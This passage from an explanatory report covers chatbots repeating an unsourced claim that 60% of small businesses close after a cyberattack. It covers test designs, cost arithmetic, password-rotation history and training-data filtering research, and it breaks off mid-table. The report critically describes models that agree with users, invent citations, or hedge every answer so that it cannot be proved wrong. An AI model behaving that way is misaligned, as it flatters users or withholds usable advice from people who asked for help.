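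| Unsourced | No study | A percentage credited only to "studies" |
| Disavowed | A statement from the supposed source withdrawing or rejecting the figure | 60% of small businesses close within six months of a cyberattack |

They would then ask about each figure in three ways, in a new conversation each time:

- **Neutral:** "How likely is a small business to close after a cyberattack?" This shows whether the model brings up the figure unprompted, as the dentist's chatbot did.
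- **Leading:** "Since 60% of small businesses close within six months of a cyberattack, how much should I spend on security?" This shows whether it corrects a user who already believes the claim.
- **Source:** "Who found that 60% of small businesses close within six months of a cyberattack?" This invites the model to make up a study.

Each answer would get four scores. The first, repetition, is whether the answer presents the claim as fact. An answer that says "most small businesses never recover" should count even though it contains no number, but one that quotes the figure to reject it shouldn't. The second is whether the answer warns the user about the figure's source.

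The third score is for invented citations, including those that credit real organisations with studies they never did. For the 60% claim, it would be correct to say that the National Cyber Security Alliance published an infographic, but wrong to say that it ran a survey.

The fourth is the model's stated confidence that a named study reported the figure as worded. Testers can check whether the study did so, even for the unsourced group, so they can calculate a Brier score.

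The well-sourced figures help identify models that warn about everything. Suppose one model warns about 90% of disavowed figures and 85% of well-sourced ones, and another warns about 70% and 10%. The first catches more bad figures, but the second would be much more useful to the dentist because the first model's warnings barely help distinguish bad figures from well-sourced ones.

The test also needs some invented figures, such as "43% of small businesses close within nine months of a cyberattack". A model that accepts this as readily as the 60% claim is agreeing with the user rather than recalling something it learned. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* used the same idea, testing 57 models on 200 made-up species names and allowing them to answer that a species was unknown. Depending on the model, between 0.5% and 92% of answers treated a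 made-up species as real.

With 50 figures in each of the four groups, three questions per figure and ten runs of each question, the test would produce 6,000 answers per model. The margin of error for a group would still be up to 14 percentage points, because repeating questions about the same figure does not increase the number of figures tested. Organisations rarely disavow a statistic, so the disavowed group would probably be smaller and its results less certain. People should grade at least a sample of the answers, because models make mistakes when grading.

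Testers should run every test once with web search off, to see what the model learned in training, and once with it on, to see what users get. If a model's training data are public, they could also count the pages in the data that carry each unsourced figure. If the model repeated the common figures more often than the rare ones, that would be the first direct evidence connecting syndicated statistics to a chatbot's answers, though not conclusive, because a figure that spreads widely may also be more plausible or easier to remember.

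## When does a wrong figure lead to bad advice?

A wrong figure leads to bad advice when the right figure would have led to a different decision. Often the decision would have been the same. For example, a chatbot might repeat the claim that 60% of small businesses close after a cyberattack, then tell the user to turn on two-step login, which asks for a second proof of identity besides the password. The advice is good even though the figure is unsourced.

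### Is a $5,000 filter worth buying?

Suppose the dentist is considering Larkfield's email filter, which costs $5,000 a year and halves the chance of a serious attack. Her practice has a 3% chance of such an attack each year, and closing would cost her $1,000,000. All these inputs are invented. Her expected yearly loss from closure is

$$\text{expected loss} = p \times f \times C$$

where *p* is the chance of an attack, *f* is the share of attacked firms that close, and *C* is the cost of closing. If 60% of attacked firms close, the expected loss is 0.03 × 0.60 × $1,000,000 = $18,000. The filter saves half of that, $9,000, so it is worth buying. If only 1% close, the expected loss is $300 and the filter saves $150.

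Whether the filter is worth buying depends on the closure figure, but that figure doesn't have to be exact. The filter saves $15,000 × *f*, which exceeds its price whenever more than a third of attacked firms close. Correcting 60% to 40% would not change the advice, and an adviser who knew only that the true share was well below a third could advise against the filter.

So far, a firm that survives an attack loses nothing, which is unrealistic. If each survivor pays a recovery cost *R*, the expected loss becomes *p* × [*fC* + (1 − *f*)*R*], and the filter saves half of this:

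| Recovery cost | Yearly saving if 60% close | Yearly saving if 1% close |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $9,000 | $150 |
| $100,000 | $9,600 | $1,635 |
| $350,000 | $11,100 | $5,348 |

With a recovery cost of $350,000, the filter is worth buying under either closure figure. The dentist can probably estimate what a few weeks without patient records would cost her, so a chatbot would do better to ask about that than about how many small businesses close.

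The other inputs can be just as misleading. Suppose recovery costs $100,000 and 1% of attacked firms close. If the chatbot takes Larkfield's 62% as the yearly chance of a serious attack, the filter's apparent saving rises from $1,635 to $33,790. The claim that the filter halves attacks would probably come from Larkfield too. If it prevents only a quarter of them, it saves $4,800, less than its price, even when 60% of attacked firms close.

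One objection is that expected loss leaves out how much worse it is to lose a whole business than to pay many small bills. People reasonably pay more for insurance than they expect to claim. But if 1% of attacked firms close, the filter lowers the yearly chance of closure from 3 in 10,000 to 1.5 in 10,000. The dentist would have to value avoiding closure at about $33 million to justify spending $5,000 a year for that reason alone.

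Two-step login is an easier decision. Suppose it is free, takes each of her ten employees half an hour to set up, and prevents one attack in five. With a recovery cost of $100,000, it saves $3,840 a year if 60% of attacked firms close and $654 if 1% do. Either is a good return on five hours' work, so a chatbot can recommend two-step login without knowing the closure rate.

### Changing passwords every month

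Advice can also be wrong when it cites no statistic. For decades, many organisations made people change their passwords every month or every few months, a rule that spread much as an unsourced figure does.

The computer scientist Gene Spafford wrote about the origin of regular password changes in *Security Myths and Passwords* (2006), a post for CERIAS, a research centre at Purdue University. As best he could find, contractors for the US Defense Department had roughly calculated that a mainframe would take several months to try every possible password, so they told people to change passwords monthly. Other organisations copied the policy, and auditors began to check for it. By 2010, the payment card industry's security standard required a change at least every 90 days, according to Transvasive's *Why Password Rotation is Bad* (2010).

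The rule gave some protection on those mainframes. Suppose an attacker needs four months to try every password. If the user never changes it, the attacker is certain to find it within that time. If the user picks a new random password each month, the attacker has a 25% chance each month, and a 1 − 0.75⁴ = 68% chance over the four. But if a faster computer can try every password in a day, a monthly change hardly helps. It also does little about a stolen password, which a thief can use long before the next change.

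People also don't choose new passwords at random. The FTC (2016), the US consumer protection agency, describes a study of old accounts at the University of North Carolina, where users had to change their passwords every three months. Many made small changes, such as increasing a number by one. For 17% of the accounts studied, researchers who knew an earlier password could guess the next one in fewer than five tries. If they could test their guesses against a stolen file of scrambled passwords, they could find the current password for 41% of accounts within three seconds each.

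These percentages may be too high for users in general. The study covered only the 7,752 accounts for which the researchers had cracked an earlier password, so people with strong passwords were probably underrepresented. Still, the results show that forced changes often fail to lock out someone who already knows a password.

The US standards agency, NIST, changed its guidance gradually. In 2009 it described password expiry as useful against some kinds of theft and ineffective against others. In the 2017 edition of its standard SP 800-63B, quoted by The Wiert Corner (2025), NIST said that services "SHOULD NOT" require periodic changes. The current edition, *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues, 2025), replaces this recommendation with a prohibition, "SHALL NOT". Both editions require a change when there is evidence that someone has stolen the password. The standard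 covers access to US government systems, and other organisations can choose to follow it.

Hickford (2024), in *Clarify recommendations about password expiration*, told NIST that many security professionals he had worked with still thought it recommended password expiry. The 2024 models that Prakash and colleagues tested also gave the old advice. Vendors' writing can be correct on this point. A list of security myths in TechChannel News (2025), apparently by a vendor's executive, explains that forced changes make passwords more predictable.

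In CERIAS's *New Myths for Old* (2026), Spafford calls password rotation "mostly wasted effort" that pushed people towards weaker and reused passwords. He argues that people stop examining a claim once enough policy memos, audit checklists and vendors' presentations have repeated it. The essay also cites several vendors' figures, including one from the security company UpGuard that 81% of workers use unapproved AI tools. Spafford names his sources, so readers can check them, but he does not examine how the vendors produced the numbers. He discloses that Claude helped him research and assemble parts of the essay.

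### Too many recommendations

Advice can be correct and still be a poor use of someone's time. For *A Comprehensive Quality Evaluation of Security and Privacy Advice on the Web*, Redmiles, Warford and colleagues (2020) collected 1,264 documents from Google searches and from sites that experts and librarians recommended. Of these, 229 were advertisements for security or privacy products and 421 contained no advice a user could act on. The remaining 614 contained 374 different recommendations.

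The researchers asked 41 security professionals to rate the recommendations, with three rating each one. The professionals considered 89% of the recommendations effective and placed 118 among the top five things a user should do. This doesn't require anyone to contradict themselves, because 41 people with five choices each could name up to 205 different items. Each professional also saw only some of the recommendations. The result is therefore better evidence that experts disagree with one another than that individual experts can't set priorities.

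Two years after NIST adopted the position that people should not change their passwords unless someone has compromised them, all three professionals who rated that advice called it harmful. On the project's website, the University of Maryland's *Priority Ranking of Advice by Experts (Computed with Matrix Factorization)* also ranks the advice by estimated priority, with lower scores for more urgent items. "Change passwords often" scores 3.67 and the opposite advice scores 5.18.

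This ranking is rough, because each item had few ratings and a statistical method filled the gaps. "Protect devices against power surges" scores 2.7, slightly ahead of "Watch out for phishing" at 2.9, while "Protect your computer from power surges" scores 5.16. "Update devices" ranks second at 1.88, but "Install latest OS updates" scores 4.09. Experts' writing would give a chatbot trained on it plenty of good advice but little agreement about what to do first.

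Experts agree on some basics. In *Replication*, Ortloff, Tang and colleagues (2025) surveyed 75 security experts. Automatic software updates received the highest average rating, 4.48 out of 5, and 83% of the experts considered two-step login good advice. In November 2025, more than 80 professionals signed an open letter against outdated advice, such as never scanning QR codes and regularly deleting cookies. According to CyberScoop's *This campaign aims to tackle persistent security myths*, they recommended two-step login, a password manager and updates instead.

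But these are experts' opinions, and neither the survey nor the letter measured how many attacks each action prevents. Redmiles and colleagues call for that kind of measurement, followed by a much shorter list of advice. Experts also sometimes misjudge what other people will do. The experts in Ortloff's survey rated password managers highly, but 44% of the 990 non-experts didn't use one.

A wrong figure can make the ranking worse. Suppose the dentist is also considering tested backups for $1,000 a year, which would lower her recovery cost from $100,000 to $40,000. The table gives each measure's yearly saving minus its price, if she took that measure alone:

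| Measure | If 60% of attacked firms close | If 1% close |
|---|---|---|
| $5,000 filter | +$4,600 | −$3,365 |
| Free two-step login | +$3,840 | +$654 |
| $1,000 backups | −$280 | +$782 |

The closure figure reverses the order. If most attacked firms close, few survive to benefit from a cheaper recovery, so preventing attacks looks far more valuable than preparing for them. The table assumes that backups never prevent a closure. If they prevented one in ten, they would be worth their price in both columns, but the order would still reverse. A vendor that sells prevention therefore benefits from the 60% claim even when it doesn't exaggerate its own product.

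### One answer in three versions

Suppose a salesperson quotes the 60% claim to the dentist and offers her the $5,000 filter. She asks a chatbot whether to buy it. The first version of the answer is confident and repeats the figure:

> Yes. Since 60% of small businesses close within six months of a cyberattack, $5,000 is a small price for protecting your practice. Install the filter as soon as possible, and have your staff change their passwords every 90 days.

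The second hedges throughout:

> Cyberattacks can be a concern for some businesses, although the risk varies. An email filter, two-step login or backups may help in some situations, but no measure is completely effective. You may want to consider your needs and consult a professional.

The third is calibrated:

> I'd turn on two-step login for your email, bank and patient records this week. It's usually free, and it's worth doing even if an attack is unlikely. A passkey or a physical security key is safer where you can use one, because a fake login page can steal a code sent to your phone. Then I'd turn on automatic updates and check that you can restore your backups. The 60% figure isn't a good reason to buy the filter. Nobody has found a study behind it, and the National Cybersecurity Alliance, which people usually credit, has disowned it. The true share is unknown but probably much lower.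 Whether the filter is worth $5,000 depends on what it would catch that your current email service misses, and on what a few weeks without your records would cost you. If you can estimate those, we can work it out.

The third answer gives firm advice about two-step login and a fairly confident judgment that 60% is too high. It leaves the question of the filter open but lists the information the dentist would need to settle it. Its warning about codes is consistent with Temoshok and colleagues, who state that neither passwords nor codes sent to a phone resist phishing.

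The second answer contains no false statements, but it is no use to her. It uses "may" for both a free setting and a $5,000 product, so she can't tell which one the chatbot is more confident in. The model that assigned 60% confidence to all ten figures had the same fault. The hedged answer also leaves her to rank the measures herself, although she asked because she didn't know how.

Doing nothing also costs money. If 1% of attacked firms close and recovery costs $100,000, a dentist who follows the first answer and buys the filter is $3,365 a year worse off on average. One who reads the second, hedged answer and does nothing loses less, missing only the $654 a year that two-step login would have saved. If recovery cost $350,000, the hedged answer would lead to the larger loss, because the filter would be worth its price and the dentist would have neither the filter nor the login.

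A developer might still prefer the hedged answer because nobody can prove it wrong. It would get a perfect score on a test that only counted false statements. To detect excessive hedging, testers would also need to check whether the answer recommends a specific action and whether it sounds more certain about well-supported advice than about doubtful advice.

Calibrated advice doesn't need a caveat in every sentence or a discussion of every bad statistic. If the dentist hadn't mentioned the 60% claim, the chatbot could have left it out, because none of its recommendations depends on the claim.

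## Does filtering or deduplicating the training data help?

Filtering and deduplication can both make a model more accurate. Whether they improve calibration is unknown, because the main training comparisons measured only how many questions the models got right and how well they predicted text. Common filters also keep a lot of vendors' writing and can remove pages that correct it.

### How a quality filter works

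Having a large model read every page of a corpus would cost too much. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, describe a cheaper method, which they used to extract an educational corpus, FineWeb-Edu, from FineWeb:

1. A large model, Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters, scored 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational value.
2. The researchers trained a small classifier on 410,000 of these pages to predict Llama's score from the text.
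3. The classifier scored all of FineWeb, which took 6,000 hours of computing on H100 chips.
4. The researchers kept every page with a rounded score of at least 3. This left 1.3 trillion of FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens, or about 9%.

The classifier scored 82% when tested on the other 50,000 pages. This score combines the share of the pages it kept that Llama would also have kept with the share of Llama's choices that it found. If both shares were 82%, Llama would have rejected nearly one in five of the pages the classifier kept.

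The filter improved test results. Models trained on FineWeb-Edu scored 37% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, compared with 33% for models trained on the same amount of FineWeb. On ARC, a set of school science questions, the score rose from 46% to 57%.

### Marketing that scores well

Llama's instructions listed five criteria, each worth a point. A page earned the first point if it had some basic information on an educational topic, even if it also contained advertising. To earn the third, it had to be coherent and introduce ideas relevant to school curricula, but it could include "some extraneous information". None of the criteria covered whether the page's claims were true or who had paid for the page.

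Suppose Larkfield publishes a clear beginner's guide called "What is phishing?", which quotes the 62% figure and ends by recommending its filter. Schools teach online safety, so the guide could well score three points and stay in the corpus, while a sales page with the same figure probably wouldn't.

An audit of Nemotron-CC suggests that quality filters can let marketing through. The dataset's developers used several classifiers to sort web pages into five quality tiers, and Idahl and colleagues applied their propella labels to 10,000 documents from each tier. Documents in higher tiers were better written and more informative on average, but the "high" tier still included heavy and pure marketing, along with some padded or incomplete text.

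Wettig and colleagues measured how two filters, FineWeb-Edu's classifier and the DCLM filter, change the mix of page formats. They used each filter to select about 30 billion tokens from their corpus of 200 billion. The DCLM filter favours text that resembles a reference collection made up mostly of GPT-4 conversations.

| Format | Whole corpus | After the educational filter | After the DCLM filter |
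|---|---|---|---|
| Product pages | 11.5% | 4.1% | 2.8% |
| Organisations' news, including press releases | 3.4% | 2.6% | 0.6% |
| Spam and advertisements | 2.2% | 0.5% | 1.4% |
| Listicles | 3.1% | 2.8% | 3.1% |
| News articles | 9.0% | 6.7% | 3.9% |

The educational filter reduced the share of product pages by almost two thirds but the share of organisations' news by only a quarter. The DCLM filter removed most of the organisations' news, but it did not reduce the share of listicles, the format of Astra's 55 small-business attack statistics. It also more than halved the share of news articles, the format of Nextgov's investigation into the 60% claim. The corpus had nearly three times as much text from news articles as from listicles before this filter, and only 1.3 times as much after it. These shares cover pages on all subjects, and the shares for security pages may differ.

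### Filtering on several labels

Idahl and colleagues object that a single score mixes separate qualities. Their 18 labels allow a developer to set a condition for each one. A rule for security text might keep documents with no more than moderate commercial bias and at least adequate information density. With guessed labels, it would sort four documents like this:

| Document | Commercial bias | Information density | Result |
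|---|---|---|---|
| Larkfield's brochure | Pure marketing | Thin | Removed |
| Larkfield's press release | Heavy | Adequate | Removed |
| A vendor's analysis of new malware | Moderate | Dense | Kept |
| "Six in ten firms breached by phishing" | None | Adequate | Kept |

This rule keeps a vendor's useful research and removes its brochures, which a ban on vendors' websites could not do. It still keeps the journalist's misreported survey, because none of the labels records where a figure came from.

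Each extra condition removes more text. Three unrelated conditions that each keep half of the documents would together keep only an eighth. Idahl and colleagues had not yet trained models on text filtered this way, and they call doing so the most important next step.

### Two results on deduplication

The most relevant deduplication test used security text. Yu and colleagues took the 1.21 billion tokens that their classifier had rated most clearly about security and removed near-copies, which left 0.23 billion. For comparison, they drew 0.23 billion tokens from the original set without removing copies. They then trained Llama 3.1 8B further on each of the two smaller sets separately. The model trained on deduplicated text did significantly better on multiple-choice security questions.

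Penedo and colleagues found that deduplicating the whole of FineWeb at once hardly helped. They began with the newest crawl and worked backwards, removing as much as 90% of the oldest crawls. To find out why, they trained one model on what remained of a 2013 crawl and another on the text they had removed from it, after deduplicating that text separately. The removed text produced the better model. The remaining text contained more advertisements and incoherent lists of keywords, probably because good pages tend to stay online, so their older copies were removed as duplicates of newer ones.

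The two results are compatible, partly because the models read very different shares of the available text. Both collections held about five copies of each document on average. (For FineWeb, deduplicating each crawl separately left 20 trillion tokens, and deduplicating all of them together left 4 trillion.) Yu and colleagues' comparison sample was 19% of the text with copies, whereas FineWeb's models read 350 billion tokens, or 1.75%. If every document had exactly five copies, a random sample of share *f* would include at least one copy of a given document with probability

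$$P = 1 - (1-f)^5$$

This gives the following comparison:

| | Security text | FineWeb |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the text with copies that the model read | 19% | 1.75% |
| Different documents read, compared with an equal amount of deduplicated text | 65% | 97% |

In the security test, deduplication gave the model about 50% more distinct documents. This alone might explain the better score, so the test doesn't show that repeating each claim less often helped. The FineWeb test had little repetition to remove, and global deduplication made the selection of pages worse. That was less likely in the security test, because the classifier had already discarded most unrelated text and removing copies was therefore less likely to leave junk behind.

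In reality, some pages have far more copies than others, so both samples would have contained more repetition than the table indicates. A commercial model trained on an entire corpus is also trained on every copy in it. Small tests like FineWeb's may therefore understate the benefit of deduplication at full scale.

*FineWeb2* (2025), the paper on FineWeb's multilingual counterpart, describes a compromise. The dataset's developers deduplicated each language across all crawls but recorded how many copies each document had. In most languages they checked, their quality filters removed an above-average share of both the documents with no copies and those with the most. They then trained up to ten times on each document from the better groups in between, which generally improved test scores.

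This could be a bad rule for syndicated marketing. A press release with forty copies might fall into one of the favoured groups, and the model would be trained on it repeatedly after all. The number of copies doesn't show whether a text was widely copied because it is good or because somebody paid a newswire to distribute it.

Deduplication works best on text that has been copied with few changes. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) reports that MinHash, a deduplication method, excels at finding templated text, such as search-engine filler that many websites share. But developers often split a large corpus into parts and deduplicate each part separately. *DataComp-LM* (2024) reports that one corpus had been deduplicated in 16 parts, and that deduplicating it as a whole would have removed another 45%. Even perfect deduplication would leave rewordings such as the reseller's.

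### Training on one kind of text

Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues (2025), in *Register Always Matters*, tested promotional text directly. They trained a series of models with 1.7 billion parameters, each on about 100 billion tokens, and varied only the kind of text. The table gives the average accuracy on nine general tests:

| Training text | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Selected mix of instructions, descriptions and opinion | 47.5% |
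| All kinds, in their natural proportions | 45.7% |
| Descriptions of things or people | 45.2% |
| Opinion | 44.7% |
| News | 41.8% |
| Promotional text | 39.3% |
| Machine translations | 37.4% |
| Song lyrics and poems | 35.8% |

The model trained only on advertisements and commercial sites scored 6.4 percentage points below the one trained on everything. On the harder ARC questions, it did worse than random guessing. So promotional text is a poor substitute for a varied corpus, but this doesn't prove that removing it from such a corpus would help. No run removed promotional text alone, and the selected mix that did best also left out news and forum discussions.

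News also did badly, although reporters check facts more often than advertisers do. These tests mostly measure common sense and school knowledge, so reliable text can still score poorly.

Wettig and colleagues searched for a good mix more systematically. They trained 512 tiny models on different mixes, used the results to predict the best proportions of topics and formats, and trained models with about a billion parameters on the predicted mixes. Average accuracy on nine tests rose from 51.6% to 54.6%, slightly above the 54.2% they got with the educational filter. Combining the new mix with that filter gave 56.2%.

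The mix that suited the tests would not necessarily help the dentist. It cut organisations' news from 3.4% of the text to 0.6%, which would remove many press releases, but it also cut news articles from 9.0% to 3.1% and increased listicles from 3.1% to 5.7%.

Wettig and colleagues also chose pages at random within each combination of topic and format, keeping the combinations in the same proportions as in the educational filter's selection. This reproduced 84% of the filter's average gain. The filter therefore seems to work mainly by favouring certain topics and formats, and it may do little to separate an accurate article about phishing from an inaccurate one in the same format.

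### Measuring calibration too

Filtering could improve accuracy and still make calibration worse. If it raised a model's accuracy from 50% to 55% and its average confidence from 55% to 70%, the gap between the two would grow from 5 to 15 percentage points.

Part of this would be easy to check because Penedo and colleagues published the models from their filtering and deduplication experiments. Anyone could give these models multiple-choice questions and compare the probabilities they assign to their answers with how often those answers are right. The results would apply only to general knowledge and to models that have not gone through post-training, which can change calibration.

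Researchers could test how filtering affects a model's answers about vendors' figures by training two models on corpora that differ in one respect. One corpus would contain the security documents labeled as heavy or pure marketing, and the other would replace them with the same amount of other security text. Both models would then answer questions about well-sourced and unsourced figures. Training from scratch takes a lot of computing. Each model that Myntti and colleagues trained took nearly 11,000 GPU hours, and models that small might not learn rare statistics at all. Training an existing model further, as Yu and colleagues did, would take less computing.

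### What else a filter removes

Blocking vendors' websites would remove their threat research along with their marketing. General-purpose filters can do worse, by removing the research and keeping the marketing. FineWeb's rules drop any page that contains a curly bracket, a symbol common in code. They may therefore remove a malware analysis that prints the attacker's code but keep the press release about it. Yu and colleagues left this rule out when they cleaned their hand-picked text. The educational filter has a similar bias, because Penedo and colleagues prompted Llama to focus on primary and middle-school knowledge so that it wouldn't favour highly technical pages.

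Removing security text would probably hurt a model more on some tasks than others. When Yu and colleagues trained Llama on all their security text, its accuracy at identifying the type of weakness behind a software flaw rose from 59.1% to 67.8%. On CyberMetric, a broader security quiz, it rose only from 85.6% to 86.6%. Removing this text might therefore make a model's answers worse for a security analyst than for the dentist. But Llama had already learned from a great deal of web text, and the experiment didn't separate vendors' pages from the rest.

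Filters may also make a model less familiar with how ordinary people write. Penedo and colleagues measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of tokens a model is choosing between at each step, so lower is better. The FineWeb model scored 23.8 on Reddit posts and the FineWeb-Edu model scored 29.9, but the FineWeb-Edu model did better on academic papers. People ask many of their security questions on forums like Reddit, where they often repeat a misconception that someone else then corrects.

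For a false or unsourced claim, the effect of a filter depends on how many corrections it removes along with the repetitions. With 285 pages repeating the 60% claim and 15 correcting it, as in the earlier example, the results would be:

| What the filter removes | Pages repeating the claim | Pages correcting it | Share repeating it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 285 | 15 | 95% |
| 80% of repetitions | 57 | 15 | 79% |
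| 80% of repetitions and 60% of corrections | 57 | 6 | 90% |
| 80% of both | 57 | 3 | 95% |

Even a filter that kept every correction would have to remove 270 of the 285 repetitions, or 95%, to leave as many corrections as repetitions. A commercial-bias filter is unlikely to remove that many, because many of the repetitions are in news articles and official statements. Removing pages could still help by leaving too few repetitions for the model to learn the claim.

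If a perfect filter removed every page that mentions the 60% claim, the model would be unlikely to bring up the figure unprompted. But when a salesperson quotes the figure and the dentist asks about it, the model wouldn't know that the National Cybersecurity Alliance had disowned it. A capable model might still reject the claim by arithmetic, as a reader could have in 2012. None of these training comparisons tested whether a model can refute a claim it has never seen. A developer who wants to keep that knowledge could leave the vendors' pages in and tell the model where each one came from.

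## Can models learn in training which sources to trust?

Models can learn to prefer the more reliable of two sources, at least when the sources are invented and the training text shows clearly which one is right. Learning this from real web text is harder. Researchers have tried metadata conditioning, which puts each page's web address before its text. Models often learn faster this way, but no known study shows that they become more sceptical of vendors' figures.

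### Putting the address first

Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, describe a version of the method called MeCo. It works as follows:

1. Take the site's name from the page's web address, such as en.wikipedia.org.
2. Add a line with this name before the text of the page.
3. Train the model to predict the page as usual. The model can use the name, but the training program counts only its predictions of the page's own tokens. Training it to predict the name as well made test results slightly worse.
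4. Leave the names out for the last 10% of training. Users don't put web addresses in front of their questions, so the model has to work without them.

If *c* is the site's name and *x*₁ to *x*ₜ are the page's tokens so far, the penalty for a page is

$$L = -\sum_{t} \ln p(x_t \mid c, x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

The name can influence every prediction, but the sum includes no term for predicting the name itself.

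The earlier example of the 60% claim shows what this could change. Of 100 pages on how many small businesses close after a cyberattack, 90 say "60%" and ten say "unknown". Suppose 80 of the pages are on vendors' sites and 20 are on newspapers' sites:

| Pages | Say "60%" | Say "unknown" | Best probability of "60%" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendors' sites | 78 | 2 | 97.5% |
| Newspapers' sites | 12 | 8 | 60% |
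| All pages, without names | 90 | 10 | 90% |

If the model can tell the two kinds of site apart by name, its lowest possible average penalty falls from 0.33 to 0.23. But the formula gives the newspapers no extra weight, so once the last phase removes the names, the model again minimises its penalty by giving "60%" a probability of 90%. Metadata conditioning can help a model keep track of which sites say what, but it doesn't train the model to prefer the better ones.

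### What the addresses improved

Gao and colleagues trained models with 1.6 billion parameters on 160 billion tokens. The model trained with site names averaged 56.7% on ten general tests, compared with 55.7% for a model trained without them. Without site names, a model needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7%, so adding them reduced the text needed by a third. The method also helped models ranging from 600 million to 8 billion parameters. The last phase of training, without site names, was essential, because a model that had them throughout averaged only 50.3% when the test questions came without them.

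One of the ten tests, TruthfulQA, checks whether models repeat common falsehoods, which makes it the most relevant to the 60% claim. With site names, the score rose from 35.2% to 38.5%, but ordinary models reached 37.8% with either more text or better-filtered text, so most of the gain didn't require site names. Gao and colleagues also trained each model only once, so some of the difference could be due to chance.

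They then put a site name in front of the test questions. On a test of common sense, the model scored 54.7% with no name, 60.9% with the name of a trivia site and 53.6% with the name of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts. A developer could in principle put the name of a reputable site in front of the dentist's question.

But a set of mostly invented site names, such as factquizmaster.com, also raised the average on the ten tests, from 56.7% to 57.2%. The model can't have learned anything about the accuracy of a site that was never in its training data, so it must have responded to the words in the name. A vendor can easily put "facts" or "research" in its own site's name.

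### Random names work as well

Gao and colleagues also changed what they put in front of each page during training:

| Label before each page | Average on ten tests |
|---|---|
| None | 55.7% |
| Only the ending, such as "org" | 56.2% |
| Name for the most common 0.2% of sites, "unknown" for the rest | 56.4% |
| A topic written by another model | 56.6% |
| Site name | 56.7% |
| A random string for each site | 56.7% |
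| Full web address | 56.8% |

The random strings worked as well as the real names. A string such as "7dsjuj3a-olp0" is meaningless, but all pages from one site share it, so the model can still learn what those pages have in common. Grouping pages by source was enough to produce the whole gain. Grouping them by topic worked almost as well, although a topic label contains no information about the publisher.

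These gains therefore may not depend on information about which sources are good. The training text contains many comments on sources, such as the National Cybersecurity Alliance's statement about its own infographic. A model could link such a comment to a site's real name but not to a random string. If that link mattered, the real names should have done better than the random strings.

A model could still learn from the pages themselves that one random string goes with better text than another. Gao and colleagues suggest two explanations for their results. The model may learn to prioritise useful sources, or the labels may only help it organise the text, without it learning which sources are better. Their tests can't distinguish these explanations, and only the first kind of learning would help with vendors' figures.

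### When labels hurt

A model trained with labels can also do worse when they are missing. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, studied this with artificial grammars, which are sets of rules for producing strings of symbols. Each grammar had five levels with two possible rules at each, giving 2⁵ = 32 combinations. Half of the training strings had labels identifying some or all of the rules, and the other half had no labels.

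The researchers then gave the models the beginning of a string, without labels, and counted how often they completed it correctly:

| Levels labelled in training | First 5 symbols given | First 10 | First 25 | First 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 83% | 82% | 83% |
| One | 80% | 82% | 88% | 86% |
| Three | 7% | 88% | 88% | 86% |
| All five | 0% | 74% | 83% | 82% |

When given only five symbols, the models trained with three or five labels failed almost completely. They had learned to rely on the labels and were bad at working out the rules from a few symbols. Longer beginnings contained enough information to work out the rules, and some of the models trained with labels then did slightly better than the model trained without them.

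Higuchi and colleagues explain this by splitting the model's task in two. To continue a text *x* without a label, the model has to estimate which label *j* would fit and then what would follow under that label:

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_j p(y \mid x, j)\, p(j \mid x)$$

Labels in training make it easier to learn what follows under each label, but the model becomes worse at estimating the label.

The same formula shows why the wording of a question could change the probability a model gives the 60% claim. Suppose a model has learned the probabilities in the example above, 97.5% for vendors' sites and 60% for newspapers'. If a question seems 80% likely to belong on a vendor's site, the model gives "60%" a probability of 0.8 × 0.975 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 90%. If the question seems only 20% likely to belong there, the probability is 67.5%. The dentist's question about an email filter is closer to the first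 case.

Metadata conditioning wouldn't necessarily make the answer to her question worse, even though it is also short. An English sentence contains far more clues than five symbols from an artificial grammar, and a commercial chatbot receives its developer's instructions along with her question.

### Tests on real text

Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, found a similar pattern with real web pages. They trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens from the educational corpus FineWeb-Edu. When each question came with five worked examples, the model trained with full web addresses averaged 47.8% on nine tests, compared with 46.7% for an ordinary model. It needed only 60 billion tokens to match the ordinary model's final score. Without worked examples, the two models were almost equal, at 46.9% and 46.7%.

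The researchers also tried MeCo's schedule but couldn't reproduce its gain. Their version averaged 46.7% with the worked examples, the same as the ordinary model. They used different training data and testing software, so this doesn't refute the original result, but it suggests that the gain depends on details of the set-up.

They also tested the most direct signal of quality, a quality score placed in front of each page. The score didn't help, and adding it to the web address removed the address's benefit. This was a weak test, though, because FineWeb-Edu contains only pages with rounded scores of 3, 4 or 5.

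Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond URLs*, repeated the experiment with more detailed labels, including quality scores on a scale about ten times finer. They also separated the parts of a web address. These are the average scores with five worked examples:

| Label before each page | Average on nine tests |
|---|---|
| None | 46.7% |
| "https://" only | 46.6% |
| Quality score of 3, 4 or 5 | 46.6% |
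| The part of the address after the site name | 46.9% |
| The same five new tokens on every page | 47.1% |
| Site name | 47.2% |
| Finer quality score | 47.3% |
| Full web address | 47.7% |

The finer score did help, so a model can benefit from information about quality. But the score measures educational value, not accuracy.

The row for the five new tokens is a reason to interpret the other rows cautiously. Those tokens were the same on every page, so they contained no information about the source, yet they did nearly as well as the site name. The model may have used them to store what it inferred about each page. Its attention to them varied with the quality of the text. In any case, most of the small gain from site names may not come from knowing the site.

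The full address had the largest effect, partly because it describes the page as well as the publisher. Many addresses end with a version of the headline, such as "60-percent-of-small-businesses-close", and the model can copy words from it when predicting the page. Copying made the training penalty fall faster, but it doesn't help the model judge the headline.

### Tags for facts that come up again

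The idea of adding site names owes much to an earlier experiment on junk text. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained models on biographies of invented people, which included facts such as birth date, university and employer. They then estimated how much information about these people the models had stored.

In the main test, only an eighth of the training text was about the people who mattered. The rest was junk about a pool of 100 million other invented people, most of whom never came up or came up only once. The researchers compared the results with those of a model that had met each useful person 100 times and had no junk at all:

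| Training text | Times the model met each useful person | Information stored, relative to no junk |
|---|---|---|
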